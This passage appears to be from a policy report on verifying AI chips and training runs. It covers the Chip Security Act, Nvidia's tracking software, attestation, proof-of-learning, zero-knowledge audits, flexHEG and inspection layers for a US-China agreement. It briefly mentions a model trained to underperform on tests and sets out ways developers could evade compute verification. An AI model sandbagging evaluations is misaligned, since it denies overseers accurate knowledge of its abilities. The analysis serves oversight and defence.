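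Avellar and Grunewald suggest another method that the amendment's catch-all category would allow. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy. Suppose a company bought 10,000 chips and secretly sold 500 of them. If officials ask for 60, the chance that the company still has all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet, and it would need a register of who owns which chip. Both versions of the bill let the department keep such a register, but neither requires it.

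**Owners' confirmations.** The amendment also accepts periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for. These can come from a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or anyone else the department considers reliable. For a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres, this saves effort at little risk, provided that the company proves it keeps continuous control of the chips, as the text requires. But that requirement mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a foreign company would have to prove. The omission looks like careless drafting, and it could become a serious loophole if officials were generous about whom they considered reliable.

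Under Cotton's bill, a licence holder would have had to report credible information that a chip was anywhere other than the place named in its licence. Under the amendment, the test is whether the chip has gone to a country under an American arms embargo or to another that the department names. Timing can show which country a chip is in much more easily than it can show whether the chip is at its licensed location. But smugglers usually go through third countries, so the narrower test could miss an early warning, such as a chip leaving its Malaysian data centre for a warehouse in Thailand.

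The duty has also become softer. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, told the department to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text says "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the department itself will have sent to Congress, so the department could limit its own duty by recommending little.

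**Reports.** Cotton's bill required licence holders to report diversion and tampering. Under the amendment, the final rule "may" include a duty to report. If the department includes one, it could be stronger than Cotton's, since it would cover every case in which a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. That includes chips that stop responding, and a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to respond from its new location. Without the duty, this law would not require an exporter to tell anyone even if a thousand chips stopped responding. Of all the changes, this one probably has the most effect on whether timing is worth having.

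Major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, so a hardware mandate with a one-year deadline would have been impossible to meet. The amendment avoids this problem by stating that nothing in it directs the department to mandate physical changes for location verification. This does not ban the department from mandating them, and another clause preserves its other enforcement powers. But if attackers learn to extract keys from existing chips, better hardware may be the only fix, and the bill would not instruct the department to seek it.

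Cotton's bill told the department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which foreign customers could reasonably read as a plan to switch off their computers. The amendment says that it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, or any mechanism that stops a chip working outside an approved area. Neither feature helps to find a chip, so not requiring them doesn't weaken verification.

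The Act covers only data-centre chips and exempts gaming hardware, as the 2023 export rule did. The exemption depends partly on how a company markets its chips, which the company can change, but the department must keep the definition up to date.

The Secretary of Commerce could waive any of the requirements after consulting three other departments. He would have to find that the mechanisms both unduly burden American competitiveness and run against national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme. He would then have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, but Congress would not vote on the waiver. There is a fair reason for the clause, since if customers could easily buy equivalent chips without tracking, the law would cost American companies sales without stopping anyone. But the waiver would still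 be discretionary, and the executive branch, which would hold that discretion, has already approved sales of chips above its own limits.

Both texts apply only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so they do not cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

### The industry's case

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full feasibility review first. The following March the association described the mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

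Some of the objections to the bill concern security. Critics have compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government proposal to build a way of reading encrypted communications into devices. Supporters answer that the exchange with a landmark reveals a chip's identity and rough location but nothing about the data on it. That is true of the timing test, though any software that answers outside messages gives attackers one more thing to probe for weaknesses. Cotton's bill directed the department to examine whether further mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities.

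Nvidia worries more that buyers will lose trust in its chips. Chinese authorities questioned the chips' security in 2025, and the company replied that they contained no kill switches or back doors. If other governments come to share those suspicions, they may prefer Huawei. The bill's sponsors expect the reverse, arguing in its text that chips with security mechanisms could let the United States relax its export rules and send partners larger shipments. Nobody can know in advance who is right, because the outcome depends on how good the alternatives are. In 2025, Transformer judged Chinese chips to be far behind.

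The objections on cost and feasibility are weaker. The industry wrote in its letter that tracking could "come at too great a cost", but the costs IAPS estimates are tiny by Nvidia's standards. On feasibility, CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, complains that the trade associations want proof that tracking works at global scale before the law takes effect, but resist the deployment that would provide it. By May 2025, Nvidia itself had said that a location-reporting system would be feasible to develop. Later that year it confirmed that it had built one, as an option for customers (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*).

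Nvidia apparently went further in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is not a neutral witness, but what Nvidia did next fits his account.

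### From a unanimous vote to the defence bill

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to explore location verification, although the administration was also relaxing limits on what Nvidia could sell. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that tracking made sense only if the government cared about restricting China's access to chips, and that its concern might not last.

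In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–0. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the bill's supporters cited a congressional investigation of DeepSeek and that month's smuggling charges. Even so, the bill had no obvious route through the Senate except as part of the defence legislation. By mid-October the House had passed its version of that legislation and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two.

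In November Huang stepped down for 11 days after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang says he doesn't believe she was a spy. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* credits the scandal with reviving the chip bills. It also quotes Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who expected President Trump to sign a defence bill with almost anything in it because he wanted the money.

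The scandal probably weakened Nvidia, the opponent best placed to get the bill removed. It can't have created the support, since the committee had voted unanimously eight months earlier. Eastland recalls that in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that stripped another chip bill from that year's defence package. This time congressional leaders accepted the Chip Security Act together with the AI Overwatch Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang.

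As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text. Eastland's sources said that the chip bills had changed little. She describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so the choice of methods apparently remains. It is unclear whether the text keeps the waiver, the optional reports and the one-year deadline. Both chambers still have to pass it, and the president has to sign it.

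### Nvidia moves first

On 30 November, the day before Huang's first closed-door session with House members, Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia had introduced it in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. A program on each server sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). Nvidia also estimates the chips' locations from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026), and customers can show the results to government auditors.

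So a company whose trade association had called tracking potentially infeasible made it compulsory for some customers before any law did. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, which is a much bigger trial than the H100 prototype. But smugglers may have moved over four times that number into China in two years, and several gaps are plain:

- The requirement applies to neoclouds, and the shell companies that buy chips and vanish may never describe themselves as such.
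- The software works on the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but it confirms a chip's identity cryptographically only on the two later ones.
- Nvidia collects the data and would lose revenue by cutting off a customer.
- The company has given no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed any penalties either.

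Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, which would help with the first gap if it visited resellers as well as cloud companies. A government rule could close the other gaps, but only if Commerce chose the stricter methods available to it.

### Thirty-one months

From Cotton's introduction of the bill to December 2026 is about 19 months. If Congress passes it this month with the June deadlines intact, the final rule is due 12 months later, which makes 31. With AI capabilities doubling every four months, by the measure of how long a task a model can complete, that is nearly eight doublings:

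2^(31 ÷ 4) ≈ 215

At the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the factor is about 21.

This figure overstates the damage in one respect. A timing test works equally well whatever the chip is running, so better algorithms don't make it obsolete, as they can a compute threshold. The harm from delay is that chips leave without any means of tracking them. Smugglers would move about 580,000 chips in 31 months at the rate implied by the estimate of 450,000 in two years, or about 260,000 at 100,000 a year, though tracking would have stopped only some of them.

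Engineering caused little of the delay, since the H100 prototype existed by 2025 and Nvidia had a product on general release by May 2026. Industry opposition caused part of it, and so did the congressional calendar, because a measure that depends on the defence bill gets one chance a year. The final 12 months are the easiest to justify, if the department uses them to write a rule that deals with silent chips and staged inspections.

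IAPS proposed timing-based location verification in 2024, and Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. The House committee passed it in March 2026, and congressional leaders agreed by 3 December to attach it to the defence bill, but as of 4 December Congress had not adopted it. On the June schedule, the final rule would come around December 2027. Nvidia's own requirement dates from 30 November 2026 and has no published start date. The most serious gaps in the June text are the optional reports, the loosely defined audits, the open category of "reliable" owners and the waiver. The law would not cover chips already abroad until someone moved them.

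## Proving what a chip has computed

A chip can pass every location check and still be training a model that an agreement forbids. Regulators have little means of finding out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' self-reported figures when they tried to govern large training runs.

Engineers have proposed several ways to back up those figures. A chip can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, an inspector can re-run samples of a training run, or a developer can prove a result mathematically while keeping the model secret. Each method proves something about a particular device, record or model. A regulator usually wants a broader conclusion, such as "no prohibited model was trained", and can only reach it by assuming things the method does not prove.

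### Signed statements from chips

*Attestation* is a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it has loaded. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate that matches it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It also computes a hash of the software it loads, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
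3. An inspector sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. The random number stops the owner from reusing an old reply.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the certificate, and the hash against a list of approved software.

Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 already has a built-in key, checks its firmware at start-up and produces signed reports. But a training run keeps loading code and data for months after the chip starts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a way to cover what is loaded later. The hardware keys sign a temporary key, which signs whatever the machine loads after start-up. An auditor with complete logs can then match each item to its signature. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are working on this method.

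The signatures prove that a device holding a certain key reported loading certain software and data. To conclude that the owner trained no prohibited model, a regulator also has to assume that:

- only the real chip can use the key, and its start-up code reports hashes truthfully;
- someone has examined the software and data behind the hashes and would recognise a prohibited use;
- the chip ran nothing else, for example after a restart with different software;
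- the owner has no other chips that could do the job.

The same program can train a harmless model or a prohibited one, depending on the data and settings, so approving the software is not enough. Petrie and Aarne also point out that attestation makes records harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running other software that keeps no records.

### Security assumptions and repairs

Vendors sell attestation as part of "confidential computing", which lets cloud customers run sensitive work on machines they share with strangers. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, the security features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia does not claim its system withstands sophisticated physical tampering, and the industry generally treats such attacks as out of scope.

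Those limits are reasonable for a cloud product. But under an arms-control agreement, the suspected cheat owns the chip and can keep it in a laboratory for years. Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken some hardware attestation. Relying on today's chips to check a hostile owner would therefore create a gap in implementation, even if the product worked as the vendor promised. Petrie and Aarne think attestation may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Between states, they would use it alongside other checks while engineers develop better hardware.

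Nvidia's early version was also limited in scale. As of April 2025, it worked on a single server, whereas the largest training runs use thousands. Nvidia had suggested its next generation of chips would support larger groups.

How fast a repair reaches installed chips depends on where the flaw is. If the flaw is in the firmware, the manufacturer can sign a new version, and a feature called rollback protection stops the owner from going back to the old one. Owners may put off installing the update, but attestation reports can show which version a chip is running, so an inspector can reject outdated versions. Records that the chip signed before the update remain in doubt.

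Under stricter schemes, each chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new licence, which would specify the oldest firmware allowed. With three-month licences, an owner could delay a firmware fix by up to three months.

Firmware updates can't fix every flaw in a chip. Ansari notes that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware itself must be replaced. Using figures from Epoch AI, a research institute, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. A flaw in the silicon could therefore matter for about that long, unless governments forced owners to scrap working chips.

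### Re-running part of a training run

An inspector can repeat some of a chip's work instead of trusting the chip. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Under *proof-of-learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and records which data it used in between. The inspector loads one snapshot, repeats the steps that followed, and compares the result with the next snapshot. Ansari describes how Yonadav Shavit adapted this for regulators. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware would save snapshots and hash them, and inspectors would examine the records of a sample of chips.

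The developer has to fix the whole record before the inspector chooses what to re-run, for the same reason that inspectors choose late in the zero-knowledge protocol for warheads. If a fraction *f* of the segments between snapshots is false, and the inspector re-runs *n* segments at random:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
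|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Checking 300 of a run's 100,000 equal segments would repeat 0.3 per cent of the work, while checking 30,000 would repeat 30 per cent. Sampling can therefore catch widespread falsification with little repeated work, but catching a brief falsification requires much more. Brief falsifications can matter because developers can change a finished model's behaviour with a short period of further training, called fine-tuning. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used in the original training.

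The formula also doesn't cover undeclared computation. The fraction *f* counts false segments in the record that the developer submitted. If the developer trains a second model on other chips and leaves it out of the record, *f* is still zero, and the inspector has no chance of detecting it by re-running segments. Sampling chips instead of training runs would help, since the developer would then have to account for each chip's time. But inspectors would need a complete list of chips to sample from, and they would miss any chips the developer had hidden.

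An accurate record can also mislead an inspector if its first snapshot contains a model that the developer trained elsewhere. The inspector would confirm every step of the declared run and still underestimate the total computation used to train the model.

Even an honest re-run of a computation rarely matches the original exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, adding the first 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many chips share the work. In training, each step starts from the results of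 the last, so small differences can grow.

The inspector therefore has to accept results within some tolerance. Honest developers will fail if the tolerance is too tight, but a cheat can pass off small changes as rounding if it is too loose. In that case, the formula overstates the chance of detection because it assumes the inspector recognises every false segment. Shorter segments give differences less time to grow, but require more snapshots. *DiFR* (2025) addresses the same problem in checks on finished models.

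Re-running also exposes the developer's weights, code and data. Shavit proposes doing this on a neutral group of computers that both sides trust. The Trilateral Initiative's partners struggled to agree on who should build a much simpler instrument for warheads, so agreeing on the computers may be harder than writing the software.

A regulator who concludes from a successful sample that nobody trained a prohibited model is assuming that the sample was large enough to catch the smallest violation that matters, that the tolerance hid nothing important, that the starting weights did not come from prohibited training, and that all relevant training was recorded.

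### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep the weights secret. The developer turns the model's calculation into equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1. Two different polynomials of degree *d* are equal at no more than *d* points, so the inspector only needs to test each equation at one random point. If the degree is a million and there are 2⁶⁴ possible points, a false equation has about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of passing. Cryptography forces the developer to commit to the polynomials before learning the point, and keeps the inspector from learning anything else about them.

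*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to audit finished models. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text or whether it refuses dangerous requests. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test material, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. Finally, the developer runs the test and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score.

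Proofs like this now take much less computation than they used to, but the amount depends heavily on what they prove. Liang and colleagues and *DiFR* also report how much computation earlier systems needed. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the proof into one part per layer of the model, so that many computers can work on it at once.

| Year | Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it | Reported in |
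|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | VGG-11, an image classifier | One training step | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| 2024 | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | One pass through the model | 803 seconds, plus 986 for commitments | *DiFR* |
| 2025 | LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | One token (a word or part of one) | 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| 2026 | GPT-2 Small, 124 million weights | One pass through the model | About 14 minutes, projected | Wang |
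| 2026 | Models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | Main operations of a test | 41 to 59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| 2026 | A model of 13 billion weights | Main operations of a test | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

These figures come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they show only a rough trend. Liang and colleagues timed individual operations, and only the main ones. Wang measured small versions on an ordinary processor and estimated the GPT-2 figure for a graphics chip. With 12 chips in parallel, the estimate falls to about two minutes. Checking a proof is much quicker than producing it, and took under half a second in Liang and colleagues' tests.

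None of the 2026 figures covers training. Wang excludes it, and Liang and colleagues avoid it because every training step would add to the proof. By a rough calculation, at 131 seconds for each sequence of 512 tokens, proving that a model of 13 billion weights had processed a trillion training tokens would take about 8,000 years on one such machine. That leaves out the calculations that update the weights, which take roughly twice as much work. Batching would reduce the total and thousands of machines could share it, but the cost would still be extremely high for a model far smaller than today's largest. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calls cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

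A finished proof is extremely reliable within its limits. For a 32-layer model, Wang calculates that a false proof would have about a 3 in 10³⁷ chance of passing, assuming that the underlying cryptography is sound. The remaining uncertainty lies in what a regulator infers from the proof:

- The deployed model must be the committed one. Liang and colleagues run the proof on a copy with rounded weights, so the copy also has to behave like the original.
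- The test must reveal the prohibited ability. A developer could train a model to underperform, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call preventing this a very difficult open problem.
- The developer must not have another model that it never committed. Ansari cites an analysis of how a company could train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below a legal threshold.

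Better cryptography would not remove any of these assumptions.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would build verification into AI hardware. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissioned the main reports on it. In the full design, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check the work locally and sign a short conclusion, such as "this model was trained with less than *X* FLOP", without revealing the code or weights. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases the keys needed to sign such claims.

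The guarantee processor would check a sample of the chip's calculations while the chip performs them. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one operation in 192 at random, someone who falsified 575 operations would have a 5 per cent chance of going undetected.

Counting a training run's FLOP is harder because thousands of chips contribute to it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full log of the operations would grow by about 1 gigabyte a second on a cluster of 100,000 chips. They propose attaching a much shorter tally to all data that leaves a chip. The tally lists each chip that contributed to the data and how many operations that chip had performed.

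Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a single total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's work, to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. If the tally instead had a separate entry for each chip, the total would be the correct 3,000. A tally for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that AI chips normally exchange.

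A developer might still disguise a model trained elsewhere as ordinary data and bring it in. The guarantee processor could require an auditor's approval for incoming data, or proof that the data had existed for some time. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ FLOP and its results could not be used in another run for three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten runs and more than two years.

FlexHEG would come closer than the other methods to establishing what a regulator wants to know. Petrie and colleagues say it could verify that nobody had ever trained a model above a given size on a particular set of devices. But it can't cover chips outside that set, and the researchers expect some chips to escape any such scheme. The guarantee processor also can't detect how people use a result. For instance, the same search for software flaws could help someone repair a system or attack it.

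Each government would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and checking randomly chosen chips against it. They also suggest putting guarantee processors from three different manufacturers in each machine and acting on the majority result.

### How long the hardware would take

According to Ansari, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms on their chips, and four more years to deploy them widely. If they had started immediately, wide deployment would have come between mid-2029 and early 2032. In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that they expected the work to take several years. They planned a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for less than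 $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet their full security requirements.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne gave separate estimates for different versions:

- An enclosure that reveals tampering, fitted to existing AI machines, could be ready in one to three years.
- FlexHEG could arrive in two to four years through new firmware or added parts, if these worked easily with existing machines.
- Building it into new chips, and waiting for those chips to replace the old ones in frontier development, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer began serious work.

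IFP has proposed a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. It would produce a mature prototype, which the industry would then have to turn into a product.

Less has been built than these plans called for. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. Power readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware, but a device that takes them does not inspect the data passing through the chip, which the full design would do. In April 2026, Ansari still classed flexHEG as plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne had wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. The full design now looks unable to meet that date.

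Further delay could make the hardware harder to require. Ansari argues that governments can require new features in AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and that this concentration may not last until the features are ready. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that lead times are too long for researchers to wait for a policy before they start. Chip companies have had little reason to hurry, and IFP thinks the market is unlikely to develop such features on its own, especially in time.

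### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. Governments could already use physical inspections, cloud companies' records and rough monitoring of electricity use. A treaty would most need meters on the chips, proof of training and limits enforced by hardware, which all still required research. This finding supports the pessimists, although Ansari relied on published work and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

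His answer is to require less of the hardware. A state with an advanced laboratory can probably defeat any chip it owns, but defeating thousands one by one would be slow and expensive. Inspectors may therefore need only *tamper evidence*, which leaves signs of an attack that they can find later, rather than *tamper resistance*, which stops the attack. Petrie and Aarne agree when the aim is to verify what chips have already done. They would require a stronger enclosure, able to disable the chip, only when a state also promises how it will use its chips in future.

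The sampling formula shows why this could work. Suppose a state has a million sealed chips and must tamper with 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a secret training run. Inspectors who examine 300 seals at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one broken. If the run needs 100,000 chips, 30 checks are enough for the same chance of detection.

The calculation assumes that tampering with a seal leaves visible signs, but people have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals. It also fails if someone alters the chip's design or the factory's output before the seals go on. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat this way than by attacking individual chips, because one change could affect every chip in a production run. Inspectors can look for such changes by taking sample chips apart, but they need to know exactly what the design should look like.

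Tamper evidence also works only if inspectors can get in. It helps against a state that wants to cheat unnoticed, but much less against one that expels inspectors, as North Korea did, or keeps them away from its most sensitive sites, as Iran has. Even when inspectors find a broken seal, the forbidden model may already exist. But for a state that accepts regular visits, the reply to the pessimists is persuasive, because tamper evidence replaces an unsolved engineering problem with methods that nuclear inspectors have used for decades.

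Proof-of-learning dates from 2021, flexHEG from 2024 and the cheapest published zero-knowledge audits of language models from October 2026. Among methods for proving what a chip has computed, only attestation is sold as a feature of AI chips, and vendors designed it for cloud security. By April 2026, neither the European Union, the United States nor Britain had adopted an independent technical check on how much computation developers used for training. Attestation still can't be relied on when a chip's owner tries to defeat it. Re-running a computation to check it requires a tolerance for differences in the results, and it exposes secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs of large training runs remain too expensive, and flexHEG is years from wide use. None of these methods can account for undeclared chips.

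## A proposed agreement to declare large training runs

Methods for proving what a chip has computed would matter most to governments that had agreed to limit or declare their training runs. The United States and China have no such agreement, but Mark Daley described a possible one in August 2026 in War on the Rocks, an American defence and foreign policy publication. In his "reference case", both governments would declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on listed chips. They would also prohibit runs above that threshold that nobody has declared or monitored.

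Neither country would have to stop or slow anything. Each would get warning of the other's largest runs, which would make an expensive emergency effort to catch up less likely. Daley regards this as a weaker bargain than a cap on AI capabilities, but still useful. The agreement depends on both governments believing that a small lead won't last. If the leader expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly, giving warning weakens its position and helps only the laggard. Daley assumes that the two sides want a deal and asks what they would need to check it.

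He limits the case to two countries for simplicity, and concedes that a real agreement would need help from other states that host chips. Their help would matter a great deal in China's case. Before the United States tightened its rules in November, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Inspectors who visited only the United States and China would miss the rented computing power.

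### What the two governments would have to build

Each country would first pass laws requiring AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A common method is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. Anyone who later alters an old entry then has to alter every entry after it, and a copy of the latest hash saved before the change will expose it. The method can't reveal chip use that the operator never recorded.

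A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow set of these records. Its staff would compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If something looked wrong, they would ask for *managed access*, a visit under rules that let the host protect unrelated secrets. Daley also proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on which breaches count as significant and what the consequences would be.

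The comparison would resemble the accounting that nuclear inspectors do for plutonium:

unexplained computation = (chips × top speed × utilisation × time) − recorded computation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. If a site runs 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, they perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the records show only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the other 1.2 × 10²⁵ is unexplained, which is enough for an undeclared run above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

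Inspectors have to estimate utilisation, unlike plutonium, which they can weigh. If the chips ran at 45 per cent while the operator claimed 40, the operator could hide about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those 90 days. With 30,000 chips, the same five-point difference would be enough to hide a run above the threshold. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list better estimates of utilisation, and of the power use expected at a given utilisation, among the problems researchers still have to solve.

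### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what the developer said it was, and that nobody was doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues don't expect any single check to be enough, and propose six largely independent layers of verification.

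| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip logs its activity for confidential analysis | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides read the data passing between chips and compare it with declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips work, and trusted computers re-run some of it | Someone has to build the sensors and the trusted computers |
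| Whistleblowers | Staff report breaches confidentially | The result depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of catching a given violation, and the layers were independent, the chance that at least one caught it would be:

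1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

But only the last three layers, the human ones, could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. If each human layer had an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting cheating, the three together would have a 66 per cent chance. The 30 per cent is only an illustration, since Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three human layers unclear.

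The layers' independence is also questionable. A government that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach the people inspectors interview. Nobody can fit a tap or a power meter to a chip that isn't on the inventory, so most of the direct evidence of a hidden site would have to come from staff and spies. Baker and colleagues intend every layer to help with hidden sites, but the technical layers could do so only indirectly, for instance by helping to account for all the known chips.

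Ben Harack and colleagues, in a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimated that verification of data centres would be possible within a few years of serious effort. Those years begin only when governments start the work and fund it. The estimate also assumes access to the data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight sets of proposals, lists on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and monitoring devices on and around the chips among the methods that Harack and colleagues include. All of these need the host's consent.

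### Known sites, new chips and hidden capacity

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, divide the work into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden capacity.

They think inspectors could already monitor known sites well enough if governments moved every relevant chip into a supervised building. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and re-run some of the declared work. If the inspectors still had doubts, the operator would switch the chips off and the inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. Shutting down a site is technically reliable, but it is the step a government would resist most. Better monitoring devices matter mainly because they would let permitted work continue.

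Tracking new chips means following each one from the factory to a supervised building. This looks feasible because few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the necessary lithography machines. In the worst case, the parties could halt production. China is the likely exception, since Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry, though he thought they were many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories as well as to a few foreign suppliers.

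If tracking works, the parties have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to show how large that search would be. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and identified facilities that house about 3 million (15 per cent) of them. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to small companies and unknown owners.

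These figures don't mean that 85 per cent of the world's AI chips are hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, such as building permits, company documents and satellite images. Inspectors with legal powers would find more, and intelligence agencies may already know of more. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is twice the top of MIRI's range for the computing power that would escape monitoring, although some of them are probably in ordinary commercial use.

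### Why small sites are hard to find

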